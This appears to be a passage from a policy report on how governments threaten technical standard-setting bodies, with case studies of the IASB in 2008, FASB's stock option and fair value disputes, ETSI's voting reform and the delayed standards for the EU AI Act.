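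The experiments measured opinions about hypothetical programmes, so they do not show that real programmes defeat bills. Two studies by Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, also found evidence of the opposite effect. When companies announced practices such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs, public support for laws requiring the same practices could increase, though the effect depended on people's political orientation.

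The two findings may be compatible. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws much stricter than what the companies offered, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies were already doing. The lift council's rule for tall buildings might both weaken support for a government takeover and make a law requiring those brakes seem normal. Dana and Nadler also cite research suggesting that some firms exceed the legal minimum in the hope of triggering tougher rules and raising their rivals' costs. A concession therefore may not always lower the risk of legislation.

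### What the models leave out

Most of the models cover a single round of bargaining, but technical bodies deal with the same governments for decades. A body that yields once may encourage later ministers to make further demands. If so, the lift council could sensibly refuse a $2.8 million concession even when refusing costs $3 million on average. A body that has recently seen a government back down may also be harder to frighten.

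Some harms are hard to express in money, including the credibility an accounting board loses when it yields to pressure. If losing the work altogether could end the organisation, its staff may be willing to give up considerably more than pC to avoid that risk, because they are risk-averse about their own jobs.

Some members would benefit from the threatened legislation. A large manufacturer that already fits emergency brakes might welcome a law that forces its competitors to do the same, and vote against the concession that would prevent the law.

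A firm can also adjust how much it pollutes or discloses by small amounts, but rules are often less flexible. A company either records stock options as an expense or it doesn't, although a board can still exempt small companies or postpone the starting date. When there are few options in between, the body is closer to choosing between full compliance and refusal, and it may not be able to concede "just enough".

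Finally, the models generally assume one government, and a firm that can deliver what it promises. Neither assumption is safe for a technical body.

### Six tests for a threat

An outsider will rarely know p or C, but can usually find out several things that determine them. The first four tests below follow from the calculations above, and the last two from the models' assumptions.

| Test | What to check | Why it matters |
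|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Can the threatener act alone, or does it need a majority, a court or another government? | Every extra approval lowers the chance of enactment |
| Ready fallback | Has it drafted a replacement rule, or found someone to do the work? | Without one, carrying out the threat may leave a gap that hurts the government |
| Date | Is there a deadline, and will the same officials still be in office then? | Without a date, the body gains by waiting |
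| Low cost of acting | What would the government lose in money, expertise and political support? | If acting costs more than it gains, the threat is empty |
| A demand the body can meet | Can the body deliver the change by its own vote? | A body cannot give what it does not control |
| United threateners | Do the officials and governments involved want the same thing? | A divided group is less likely to act, and the body can play its members off against each other |

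Two of the six tests, legal power and a demand the body can meet, are close to necessary, so the tests should not be given equal weight. If the government has no way to carry out its threat, or the body has no way to comply, the other four hardly matter. Weakness on those four is more likely to lead to delay or a partial concession than to outright refusal. In each case the body's own beliefs matter, so its minutes and consultation papers are better evidence than the official's account of how serious the threat was.

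The lift minister meets only some of these tests. She can introduce a bill but needs parliament to pass it. She has named her ministry as the fallback, but it has no draft rule and no engineers. Her deadline, the end of 2021, is clear. Taking over the work would be expensive, though perhaps not prohibitively so. The council can require brakes by its own vote. Only one government is involved, although her colleagues may not want to spend parliamentary time on lifts. The council will most likely change its rules before the deadline but give her less than she asked for, because the date is clear and the demand is achievable but the fallback is weak.

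## Accounting boards: does the government hold a lever and a date?

Officials have threatened accounting boards several times. Outsiders can check these cases more easily than most, because the boards vote on written proposals and officials have usually stated their demands in public. In the fastest case, the IASB changed a rule six days after EU finance ministers demanded the change.

### The international board in October 2008

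Fair value is the price at which a well-informed, willing buyer and seller would exchange an asset. Under IAS 39, the IASB's standard on financial instruments at the time, how a bank reported an asset depended partly on what it intended to do with it. David Tweedie, who chaired the board, gave the House of Commons Treasury Committee (2008) the example of a government bond. A bank that meant to trade the bond recorded it at fair value, in this case the market price, and included every change in that price in its profit. A bank that meant to hold it to maturity kept it at cost. A bank that had not decided could classify it as "available for sale", reporting the market price but leaving gains and losses out of profit until it sold the bond. If the bond cost €100 and its market price fell to €70, the trading bank's profit fell by €30, while the bank holding to maturity reported no loss unless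 it had reason to think the borrower would not pay.

By autumn 2008 mortgage-backed securities had few buyers, so banks had to report heavy losses on any they had classed as trading assets. American rules let banks move assets out of that class in rare circumstances, but IAS 39 did not. European leaders took up the issue in Paris on 4 October. On 7 October the EU's finance ministers said European banks must not be treated differently from American ones. They welcomed the Commission's readiness to act and expected a solution "by the end of the month", in time for third-quarter accounts, according to the Commission press release in Mondo Visione's *Accounting Standards* (2008). The next day Charlie McCreevy, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that the Commission was "urgently" changing the EU's own rules. IAS Plus' *Commissioner McCreevy urges easing accounting rules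 for banks* (2008) reported that he hoped national supervisors would let banks use the change straight away.

McCreevy's lever was a carve-out, in which the EU adopts an international standard with parts removed. The EU had removed parts of IAS 39 this way a few years earlier. Accountancy Age's *EC proposes carved up IAS39 proposal* reported that Ireland's trade minister was among those who objected. The IASB left its own text unchanged. This time officials planned to remove the restrictions on moving assets between categories. Critics quoted in Accountancy Age's *Europe battles over fair value carve out* said that banks could then have moved any instrument, including credit default swaps, without reporting the transfer. The Commission could delete words from a standard but not add any, so it could not attach safeguards.

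*IASB Relents on Mark to Market Rules* (Rega, 2008) reported that the foundation that oversees the IASB waived public consultation on 10 October. The board normally allows at least three months for comments. It met on Monday 13 October, and Tweedie told members that the immediate issue was political, according to IAS Plus' *Reclassification of Financial Instruments Under IAS 39*. Members considered also copying the American test for writing down impaired assets, which discouraged American banks from reclassifying. They could not reconcile the two sets of rules quickly and voted 11–2 to leave the test out, so European banks got the American flexibility without that deterrent. By the same margin, they backdated the change to 1 July and agreed to skip consultation.

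The amendment was still narrower than the carve-out. It excluded derivatives, applied only in rare circumstances (the board said the crisis was one) and required banks to disclose what they had moved. EFRAG, the EU's advisory group, approved it the next day, also without public consultation (*IAS 39 and IFRS 7 Amendments*). On 15 October the member states voted for it unanimously and the Commission adopted it.

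About a third of 219 European banks that reported under international standards made extensive use of the change right away, in their 2008 accounts. On average, these banks reclassified assets equal to 3.9% of their total assets and 131% of their book equity. They reported an average return on equity of 1.3%, compared with −1.4% under the old rule. Finland's Pohjola Bank reported 4.76% instead of −4.55%. Mazars' *Widespread use of the amendment to IAS 39* found that 11 of the 12 European banks it examined had reclassified assets, avoiding €13.5 billion of losses.

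The amendment allowed but did not require banks to reclassify assets, so the evidence that they did so helps justify coding the case as substantive change. The cause of the amendment is unusually clear. Tweedie told MPs of "a blunt threat to blow the organisation away" and said, "We did the minimum we could do". He had an obvious interest in blaming the Commission, but the ministers' written deadline and the record of the board's meeting support his account.

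The Commission passed nearly all of the six tests. It needed the consent of member states and Parliament, but Tweedie believed Parliament was ready to give it. It had a draft, a deadline and a demand the board could satisfy in one meeting. Acting would have taken little effort, because deleting a few words requires no new staff and leaves the rest of the standard in place. The Commission was weakest on the unity test, since French officials were driving the carve-out and other states opposed it.

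The board had much more to lose, so C in the bargaining model was very large. The United States was moving towards international standards, and Tweedie told MPs that another European carve-out would have "crippled the whole global process", according to Accountancy Age's *Tweedie nearly quit after fair value change* (2008). The carve-out was an effective fallback partly because it would have produced such bad accounting.

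### The Commission asks for more

The pressure continued after the concession. On 15 October the Commission said it would propose further changes by the end of the month, "by all legal means if necessary", according to IAS Plus' *EC Declaration on IAS 39 and IFRS 7* (2008). On 20 October the Accounting Standards Committee of Germany (2008) warned that going further could start a "race to the bottom" with American rules. The next day the Commission met regulators, banks, insurers, investors and accountants in Brussels. Participants wanted a global solution through the IASB's normal procedures, and some said the meeting had in effect ruled out a carve-out, according to Hughes and Tait's *EU: Hands off Fair Value Accounting* (2008).

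The Commission nevertheless wrote to the IASB on 27 October with three requests for year-end accounts, summarised in IAS Plus' *EC asks IASB to amend IAS 39* (2008). It wanted banks to be able to reclassify assets they had chosen to carry at fair value. It asked whether synthetic collateralised debt obligations, securities built from credit derivatives, contained a derivative that banks had to value separately. It also wanted less of the fall in the value of available-for-sale assets to count against profit.

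This time the board followed its procedures and held public meetings in London, the United States and Tokyo. In December it put some proposals out for consultation but made no immediate changes, as Accountancy Age's *IASB moves on key G20 demands* reported. On derivatives, it kept its existing rule and said that FASB would bring American practice into line. The Federation of European Accountants, FEE (2009), pointed out in a letter to Tweedie that FASB's draft guidance had not closed the gap. By then most banks had finished their 2008 accounts, so the Commission's deadline had passed.

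Several things had changed since early October. The ministers had argued for equal treatment with American banks, and the board had largely given them that. An investment industry witness told the MPs' hearing that at least one of the new requests moved away from American rules. The people who would have used a second carve-out were telling the Commission they did not want one. Yielding again would also have harmed the board more than yielding the first time, because people in other countries were already asking Tweedie whether it had become a European body. He told MPs, "We could not survive another one."

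### Stock options: two attempts at the same rule

FASB provides a closer comparison because it tried twice, about ten years apart, to make companies record the cost of employee stock options. An option gives an employee the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Under the old American rule, a company that granted options to buy at $50 when its shares traded at $50 recorded no cost, although employees valued the options. FASB had also been under pressure to require expensing, and it resumed work on the issue in 1992 partly because Senator Carl Levin had introduced a bill to mandate it.

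In June 1993 FASB proposed that companies disclose the cost of stock options and, three years later, start deducting it from profit. Technology companies held protest rallies in Silicon Valley, and the six largest accounting firms sent a joint letter of concern, according to the SEC Historical Society's *"Worthless" Stock Options*. Senator Joe Lieberman introduced a bill to nullify the proposal and make the SEC redo the standard-setting process. Dennis Beresford, then FASB's chairman, later said the bill would effectively have put the board out of business. On 3 May 1994 the Senate voted 88–9 for a non-binding resolution against expensing. It also voted almost unanimously that Congress should not legislate accounting rules, as Beresford (1994) reminded Levin in a letter ten days later.

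The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, at first defended FASB but then advised it not to risk its future over the rule, advice he came to regret. In December 1994 the board voted 5–2 to require only a footnote (Wood LLP, *FASB Harsh Option Cost Rule Reversed*), and it issued the weaker standard in October 1995. James Leisenring, one of the two dissenters, later said that his colleagues had backed down when nobody supported them.

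The board tried again after the Enron scandal. In July 2004 the House voted 312–111 to limit expensing to options held by a company's five top executives until officials had studied the economic effects. But Treasury & Risk's *Can Congress Derail Options Expensing* (2004) reported that the Senate was unlikely to take up the bill because Richard Shelby, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, opposed it. Ten years earlier, Shelby had been a sponsor of the stock options amendment *Lieberman (and Others) Amendment No. 1668* (Lieberman, 1994). Four other senators, including Levin, publicly backed the board, according to Accounting Today's *Accounting Rulemakers Get Support from Senate* (2004). FASB made concessions on some technical points raised in comment letters, but on 16 December it unanimously approved the expensing rule, according to Frederic W. Cook & Co.'s *FASB Issues Final Statement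 on Accounting for Share-Based Payment* (2004). The SEC's chief accountant welcomed the rule the same day.

The 1994 retreat counts as substantive change. Lieberman wanted to stop a new rule, so the final rule should be compared with the draft. A coder who compared it with the old rule would find only an extra footnote. The documents and the participants' recollections show that political pressure caused the retreat. The 2004 bill did not change the rule it targeted.

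The SEC's position explains the different outcomes in 1994 and 2004 better than the drafting of the bills does. In 1994 the SEC, which recognises FASB's rules, advised the board to retreat, and in 2004 it supported the board throughout. Business opinion had also shifted. By mid-2003 nearly 300 public companies, including Microsoft, had started expensing options, and large accounting firms had dropped their opposition. On drafting alone, the later threat looks stronger, because the House had passed a specific bill with a clear fallback. Lieberman's earlier bill never became law and would have left the SEC to rebuild a system it had delegated for twenty years.

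The Sarbanes-Oxley Act had also changed who could put financial pressure on the board. Before 2002, about a third of FASB's budget came from voluntary contributions by accounting firms, their professional association and some 1,000 companies, so opponents of a rule could also be donors. The Act replaced these contributions with compulsory fees. Beresford worried that the board, though less dependent on business, was now more exposed to the SEC and Congress, since officials could delay its budget. In 2004 that risk hardly mattered because the SEC wanted the rule. Too many other conditions changed between the two attempts to say how much difference the new funding made.

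### Three weeks in March 2009

FASB next faced a threat with a deadline on 12 March 2009, when members of a House subcommittee told its chairman, Robert Herz, to issue new guidance on fair value within three weeks or face legislation, according to Insurance Journal's *Congress Gives U.S. Official 3 Weeks to Revise Mark-to-Market Accounting* (2009). Paul Kanjorski, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, said one of several pending bills would become law by early April. The senior Republican on the full committee made a similar threat. One bill would have put FASB under a new body whose members included the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chairman. The SEC's acting chief accountant said his agency could work with FASB within the three weeks.

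Kanjorski objected to how companies recorded long-lasting falls in the price of a security, but he did not want to abolish fair value. His *Opening Statement of Congressman Paul E. Kanjorski* (2009) described a bank in Atlanta that expected to lose $44,000 in payments on three mortgage securities, starting in about 15 years. Under the rules, it had to report a loss of $87.3 million, because the market price had fallen by that much.

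FASB voted on 2 April, three weeks later. It gave companies more room for judgement when a market had become inactive, and required more frequent disclosure of fair values. It also let many companies split a loss like the Atlanta bank's. The part due to expected missed payments would still reduce earnings, but the rest could go into a separate category called other comprehensive income. *FASB Approves New Mark-to-Market Guidance* (Journal of Accountancy, 2009) reports that this last change passed by only 3–2. *FASB Compromises on Fair Value* (Cohn, 2009) names the dissenters as Thomas Linsmeier and Marc Siegel, and notes that the board had received more than 600 comments.

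This was substantive change, but the threat did not cause all of it. FASB had been working on the guidance for inactive markets for months, and Herz had expected to finish it by the end of June, so the hearing mainly sped it up. The split between types of loss is better evidence of the threat's effect, because Herz had told the subcommittee that a project on it would take at least a year.

FASB's concession gave European ministers a new reason to press the IASB, and in June 2009 they complained that the American changes could put European companies at a disadvantage. Tweedie refused to copy the changes and told the ministers that the board would keep to its existing plan. Several weeks earlier, it had decided to speed up a full review of IAS 39, with the first part ready for 2009 accounts. According to The Accountant, the French and German finance ministers accepted this. The IASB published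 the new rules on classifying assets that November. These rules make the Commission's requests of October 2008 harder to code, because a replacement standard appeared within three years. The fairest entry is probably "no change", with a note that the board sped up its overhaul of the standard while under pressure.

### The tax disclosure riders

House Republicans have tried to use FASB's budget against its 2023 tax disclosure rule, so far with little effect. The rule requires a company to name each jurisdiction that receives more than 5% of its tax payments. Before the board adopted it, fifteen House Republicans objected that foreign competitors would learn too much about American companies' tax strategies.

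When the president signed a spending law without the House's budget condition in November 2025, FASB's chair, Richard Jones, told reporters that the rule was "out, it's issued, it's effective", CFO Dive reported. Companies had to follow it in their 2025 accounts. Lugo's *Accountants' New Warning* had quoted a transparency campaigner who thought the Senate had no interest in the House's approach.

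The House committee's spending bill for fiscal 2027, approved 34–28, omits the condition. Flook and Leddy write in *House Panel Advances Bill Slashing IRS Enforcement Budget, SEC Funds* that the accompanying report takes a milder step, directing the SEC to brief the committee on the rule's effects and recommend ways to ease the burden on companies. The directive states no consequence, so it is not a new threat, and the original threat is still pending.

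The rider failed most of the tests. It needed the Senate's agreement and, like most funding threats, it had no fallback and carrying it out would have had serious drawbacks. It was also badly timed, because withdrawing the rule saves companies much less once they have built systems to collect the data and published the first figures. The SEC's recommendation is worth watching. If the SEC asked FASB to narrow the rule, the board's position would be closer to the one it faced in 1994 than in 2004.

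### The SEC and the international board's money

In September 2025, SEC chair Paul Atkins warned the IASB about its funding. His lever was the SEC's 2007 decision to stop requiring foreign companies to reconcile their accounts to American rules. According to Cooley's *SEC Chair Atkins Urges IFRS Foundation to Forego ISSB Support*, the SEC made that decision partly because the IASB's parent foundation had been able to obtain stable funding for the board. In 2021 the foundation announced a second board, for sustainability standards, and its trustees now raise money for both. Atkins wanted funding that "prioritizes the IASB", as quoted by esg.guide.

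The SEC can reopen its decision without Congress and could restore the old reconciliation requirement. But Atkins gave no date, and the foundation can meet only part of the demand because it can give the IASB a larger share of its money but cannot make governments contribute.

*IFRS Foundation plans overhaul* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the foundation announced plans in August 2026 to strengthen both boards. This is weak evidence that the warning worked, because Atkins had asked the foundation to put one board ahead of the other. The threat is pending until September 2028, and the tests suggest the outcome will be delay or a partial concession.

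### What separates the successes from the failures

The table applies five of the six tests to each threat. It omits the sixth, whether the body could meet the demand, because the board could do so by its own vote in every case but the last.

| Threat | Legal power | Fallback | Date | Cost of acting | Unity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IASB, early October 2008 | Commission, with consent of member states and Parliament | Carve-out drafted | End of October | Low | Agreed on the aim, divided on the carve-out | Substantive change |
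| IASB, late October 2008 | Same | Further amendments announced | Year-end accounts | Higher, as users opposed it | Weak | No change |
| FASB, options, 1993–94 | Congress | SEC redoes standard-setting | None | High | Strong once the SEC advised retreat | Substantive change |
| FASB, options, 2004 | Congress | Expensing for top five executives only | None | Moderate | Senate leaders and SEC opposed | No change |
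| FASB, fair value, 2009 | Congress | Several bills | Three weeks | Moderate | Both parties, with SEC cooperation | Substantive change |
| FASB, tax disclosure, 2025 | Congress, through a spending law | None | Passage of the law | High | Little Senate support | Pending, no change so far |
| IASB, funding, 2025 | SEC alone | Old reconciliation rule | None | Falls mainly on foreign companies | One agency | Pending |

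Three of the five closed threats produced substantive change, but these are among the best-known disputes in accounting, so they don't show how often such threats succeed in general. Comparing threats against the same board is more useful. FASB retreated when the SEC advised it to or helped set the timetable, and held firm when the SEC backed it. Congress can override the board by legislation, but the SEC has day-to-day authority over whether companies must follow FASB's rules, so its support gives the board a good indication of whether it could withstand a bill.

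A threat could work without a deadline, as Lieberman's did, and a deadline did not guarantee success, since the Commission had one in late October 2008 and still failed. Deadlines did affect the quality of the work. Tweedie admitted to MPs that the October amendment contained a mistake in its transition rules, adding, "That is what happens when you do not consult."

### Should a board yield?

The EU had made the IASB's standards compulsory for listed companies from 2005, and McCreevy thought this "entitles the customer, the EU, to have a say". He told Maher and Moody, in *Charlie McCreevy*, that the EU could adopt or reject a standard but not change it, so governments took the blame for rules they had hardly influenced. Even some of the board's defenders accepted part of this argument. Stephen Haddrill, who spoke for British insurers at the MPs' hearing, called the Commission's conduct bullying,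 but also said that the board had "grown up as a club" and needed firmer legal standing. Tweedie acknowledged a gap in the board's legitimacy, because no international equivalent of the SEC oversaw its trustees. The trustees were then planning a group of public regulators to do so.

In his 1994 letter, Beresford argued against yielding because a board has neither the mandate nor the competence to pursue economic goals, and because leaving a cost out of the accounts does not make it disappear. He cited American savings and loan institutions, whose regulators had bent accounting rules to help the industry and done more harm than good. In 2008, when an association of investment professionals surveyed its EU members about suspending fair value, 79% opposed it. Tweedie pointed to Japan, where banks had avoided writing down bad loans and the economy had stagnated for a decade.

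Paul Boyle, who headed Britain's Financial Reporting Council, proposed a middle position based on central banks, in which politicians set the objective and experts make the decisions and explain them in public. This seems right for ordinary business, but it does not tell a board what to do when a government is ready to impose a worse rule. If the board refuses to yield, voters and investors can at least see that politicians wrote the rule, whereas a rule the board adopts under pressure carries the board's authority. In 2008 it was Tweedie who had to answer MPs' charges of being "spineless".

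He argued in his defence that the carve-out would have let banks move assets without telling anyone, and he was probably right on that narrow point. The amendment required banks to disclose what they had moved and what it would have been worth at market prices, so outsiders could later work out how much loss the banks had kept out of their profits.

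## European standards bodies: could the government do the work itself?

In October 2008 the Commission could easily threaten the IASB, because it only had to delete words from an existing standard. It rarely has that option with product standards. If CEN, CENELEC or ETSI fails to deliver a specification the Commission has asked for, there is usually no text to delete, and the Commission would have to write one or find someone else who could. Since 2022 it has been in dispute with these organisations over who votes on standards and how long standards take to produce. It settled the voting dispute by law, but the delays have been much harder to deal with, because it has little to put in place of a missing standard.

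### From request to harmonised standard

EU product laws set broad health and safety requirements and leave most of the technical detail to standards. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), describes how these standards are made. The Commission drafts a request, consults interested parties and submits the revised text to the member states for approval. If the standards organisation accepts the request, a technical committee begins drafting. On the committee, national delegations and representatives of small firms, consumers and social interests try to reach consensus, while the Commission monitors whether the work still matches the request. Products that follow the adopted standard are presumed to comply with the law only once the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal.

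A finished standard is much less useful to manufacturers until the Commission cites it, because without the citation they often have to pay an outside assessor to confirm that a product complies.

Many drafts start from an international text. Under long-standing agreements, CEN and CENELEC can adopt standards from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, which makes it easier for a manufacturer to sell one design in Europe and abroad.

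### What common specifications can replace

The Commission adopts common specifications through implementing acts, which do not require a new law. According to Kommerskollegium, ten product laws already provide for common specifications. The Commission has used this power in some fields, for example in Implementing Regulation 2022/1107, which covers certain high-risk diagnostic tests, including tests for HIV and hepatitis.

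Other fields would be harder, partly because of copyright. In March 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled in favour of two campaign groups that wanted public access to harmonised standards. ISO and IEC restrict copying of their standards and have been in litigation with the Commission. Kommerskollegium reports that since the ruling, the Commission has received no harmonised standards for citation that are based on ISO or IEC texts.

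Common specifications could fill the gaps this leaves, but the obvious text to use is often the one in dispute. If the Commission copies an ISO standard into EU law, it may face another lawsuit. If it writes something different, European manufacturers may need separate designs for home and export, and World Trade Organization rules call for technical regulations to build on any relevant international standards.

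### ETSI's voting rules

CEN and CENELEC are associations of national standards bodies. ETSI also admits companies, and has more than 900 members from over 60 countries. In its standardisation strategy of February 2022, the Commission complained that decision-making in these organisations, especially ETSI, gave some corporate interests uneven voting power, and that some multinationals had more votes than the bodies that represent the full range of interested parties. At the same time, it proposed a law to change this.

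The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022), now allows only national standards bodies to decide whether to accept a Commission request for a standard, whether to start the projects it requires, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the standard. The legislators did not name ETSI. They welcomed cooperation with international stakeholders but insisted that decisions on requested standards take account of "the interests, policy objectives and values of the Union".

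The law also penalises an organisation that refuses to follow the voting rule. The Commission may not send it new requests, and without them it cannot start new harmonised standards. Officials would only have to stop sending requests to enforce this. They might eventually need someone else to do the work, but the loss would affect ETSI first.

ETSI did not publicly oppose the change. On 19 October 2022, the day the member states' ambassadors endorsed the final text, ETSI (2022) welcomed a stronger role for national bodies in accepting and refusing requests, but did not mention the other two decisions. It said the change should not affect wider international participation in drafting and that its governing bodies were working on its rules. Parliament and the Council adopted the law that December and gave the organisations until 9 July 2023 to comply.

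ETSI's General Assembly then created a new group for these decisions. The group approved its terms of reference on 31 March 2023. Under ETSI's *Terms of Reference of the National Standardisation Bodies Group*, only national standards bodies from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) can vote in the group. ETSI board members and national organisations from elsewhere may join the discussion. The General Assembly, where companies also sit, could still dissolve the group, but that would break the condition for ETSI to receive requests.

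CEN and CENELEC had less to change, because companies did not vote in them directly. Their technical boards agreed unanimously to reserve decisions on requested work for members from the European Economic Area, starting with decisions launched on 10 July 2023. Members from other countries, such as Britain, still take part in the work but no longer have a deciding vote.

The 2022 bill is best coded as a threat carried out, because the EU legislated before the organisations changed their rules. A coder could instead start the case in December 2022 and treat the loss of requests as the threat. The case would then count as substantive change with a documented cause, because ETSI's terms of reference cite the regulation as the reason for the new group. On either reading, the Commission secured the transfer of powers it wanted within about seventeen months. It met little open resistance, perhaps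 because the organisations could comply by changing their own procedures and would have lost a great deal by refusing.

It is less clear whether the reform has changed any standards. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of votes before and after July 2023. A researcher could make one by counting every ballot on requested work twice, once with all the votes that the old rules allowed and once with only those from the European Economic Area. If the two counts almost always agreed, the reform would have shifted power without changing the decisions. The recount would be difficult for ETSI, because there is no record of how members that can no longer vote would have voted.

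The regulation may have only a small effect, because it covers decisions at the beginning and end of the process and deliberately leaves drafting open to everyone. An engineer from a multinational can still write the clause that national bodies later approve, and those bodies may rely on the same engineer to judge it. This fits Baron and Larouche's doubt that the faults the Commission finds in standards come from who sits on the committees.

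### Late standards for the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the supporting standards. They gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in 2021. The standards were due by August 2025, a year before the first high-risk rules were to apply.

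By April 2025 the two organisations had said that the work would run into 2026. When Kroet asked whether the delay would cause problems for companies, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission "might consider temporary alternative solutions" to guide them (*EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*). He added that companies could develop high-risk systems without the standards, but that complying would be harder.

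This does not count as a threat under the test used in this report. Regnier did not tell CEN and CENELEC to do anything by a particular date, and guidance for companies would not take away any of the organisations' powers. The AI Act came closer to a threat, because it lets the Commission adopt common specifications if the standards fail to appear. But that was a standing power, part of the shadow of hierarchy over the work from the start.

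The standards were not ready by the end of August. At a joint meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026. The boards told JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the work and have it finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups that would normally finish the drafts would instead receive them for information and final comments.

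A European standard normally goes through a public consultation, called the Enquiry, and then a Formal Vote. The boards also decided that the AI standards could skip the vote if the Enquiry was positive. Comments received during the Enquiry would go into the next version, so a valid objection might not change the text that companies used first. The IASB took a similar risk in 2008, when it skipped consultation and made a mistake in its transition rules. The AI standards would still go through the Enquiry, so outsiders could at least find errors before publication.

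On 15 October, while the boards were still meeting, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* that the Commission was not considering common specifications as a replacement for the standards, even though the standards would miss the August 2026 date. The Commission had the legal power to adopt common specifications, but its officials had told EU lawmakers that there was not enough time or resources to develop them.

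### Why the bodies hurried anyway

If the Commission could not write the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC had little reason to fear that it would. Their statement mentions "urgent demand" for the standards but not common specifications, the Commission's fallback. They may have believed until that week that the Commission could use this fallback, but other explanations are possible in which they were not mistaken.

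The most direct pressure came from the law's deadline. From August 2026, companies would have to meet the high-risk requirements whether or not a standard existed. In the bargaining model, C was therefore large for companies on the committees that expected the date to hold, even if the Commission never took over the work. Bertuzzi reported that the delays were adding to calls to postpone the obligations, and a company that wanted a postponement had less reason to hurry.

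CEN and CENELEC also had to think about later requests. The Commission planned to revise the 2012 regulation in 2026 to make the system faster and more flexible, and a prominent failure would have strengthened the case for sending work elsewhere. The Commission could make that threat without any AI engineers of its own. The technical boards, not JTC 21, ordered the shortcuts, and they had particular reason to worry about losing work because they are responsible for standards in every field. Concern about future requests is probably the best explanation of the boards' timing, but this is an inference.

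Private pressure may also have contributed. The boards said they had acted "in consultation with institutional partners", which could include the Commission. Without their minutes, a coder would have to record another cause as equally plausible. Still, the case shows that a body is not always free to wait, even when the government's fallback is not credible. In intermodal transport, a credible fallback failed to produce a standard.

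The measures have not solved the problem. According to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, several standards were later expected only by April 2027, after the boards' own target. Some governments called for a freeze on parts of the AI Act until the standards were available. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving the high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028. It also began preparing non-binding guidelines in case the standards were still missing, roughly as Regnier had suggested. Developers of general-purpose AI models could sign a separate code of practice, but that did not replace the missing standards for high-risk systems.

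By then the delay was putting pressure on the Commission as well as the standards organisations. Each missed deadline strengthened the case for postponing the law, and the Commission could not settle the matter by publishing its own specifications. When a law needs a technical body's standards to be workable, the body's failure to deliver them may weaken the law before it harms the body.

A strict coder would leave this episode out of the success rate because nobody made a qualifying threat. If a more generous coder counts Regnier's remark, the window runs to April 2028 and the outcome is pending. So far the organisations have changed their procedures, which matters to the people who lost a chance to revise the drafts. But the Commission wanted finished standards, so the change should count as substantive only if the organisations deliver them.

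### Making the fallback broader

The Commission had meanwhile been seeking the same power in more fields. On 21 May 2025 it proposed a package of two bills that would extend common specifications to sixteen more product laws, including the one on lifts. One of the bills, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), argues that businesses need another way to show compliance when harmonised standards do not exist, are insufficient or cannot arrive in time. This is a reasonable concern for a manufacturer that would otherwise pay for an outside assessment.

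The *Joint statement Common Specifications* asked for strict criteria that would keep common specifications as a fallback and prevent a parallel system, and wanted the proposal aligned with the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation. Under that law, the Commission must first request a standard. It can adopt common specifications only if the standards organisations refuse the request, miss the deadline or deliver something that does not meet the request, and if no suitable standard is about to be cited. Kommerskollegium found the conditions in the 2025 package vague because they did not explicitly require the Commission to consider a harmonised standard first or make clear whom it would consult.

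Strict criteria would protect the standards organisations from a rival, but they might also make the threat more effective. Halfteck argued that for a legislative threat to work, the target must also believe it will be left alone if it complies. Under the machinery conditions, an organisation knows it can prevent a takeover by delivering an adequate standard on time. If the Commission can act whenever it considers the existing standards insufficient, prompt delivery protects the organisation less, so it has less reason to hurry.

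The bill had reached the stage of detailed text comparison by 12 March 2026, when the Council's secretariat circulated a four-column table on the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

### Whose delay is it?

Industry groups objected that the package would not fix the cause of the delays. EGMF, the European garden machinery federation, joined a statement that blamed late citation in the Official Journal and the consultants who assess draft standards for the Commission. The *Joint statement Common Specifications* reported that, on average, only 19% of the harmonised standards assessed had received approval as of August 2022. The Commission had tightened its supervision after the *James Elliott* judgment, so the assessors may have become too strict. But the low pass rate could also mean that many drafts did not meet the legal requirements.

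CEN and CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe’s Prosperity*, a reply to EU lawmakers after a hearing in March 2026, breaks the time down further by stage. Speakers at the hearing had cited an average of eight years per standard, and CEN and CENELEC countered with the Commission's average of 6.1 years for 2024.

| Stage | Who is responsible | Average time in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and adopting the request | Commission | 1.7 years |
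| Drafting, including assessment | CEN and CENELEC, with the Commission's consultants | 3.1 years for European texts, 4.4 for texts based on ISO or IEC work |
| Submitting the standard for citation | CEN and CENELEC | 0.3 years |
| Citing it in the Official Journal | Commission | 0.9 years |

CEN and CENELEC say they account for "around half of the total time", but their share in the table is higher. Drafting and submission take 3.4 of the 6.0 years (57%) for a European text and 4.7 of the 7.3 years (64%) for a text based on international work.

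Their estimate makes more sense if the Commission's assessments explain the extra time that harmonised standards take to draft. Other European standards, which do not go through these assessments, take 2.6 years if they start in Europe and 2.7 if they start from ISO or IEC work. Subtracting the extra time lowers the organisations' share to 48% for European texts and 41% for international ones.

That calculation probably attributes too much of the delay to the Commission. Harmonised standards have to support legal requirements, often about safety, and may be harder to write. The gap is also much larger for international texts, at 1.8 years compared with 0.5 for European ones. If assessment were the only cause, it would have to delay one group over three times as much as the other. Adapting an international text to EU law may also take a lot of time. Even so, the Commission alone spends 2.6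 years on requests and citation, and pressure on CEN and CENELEC would not shorten those stages.

### The 2026 proposal and its rivals

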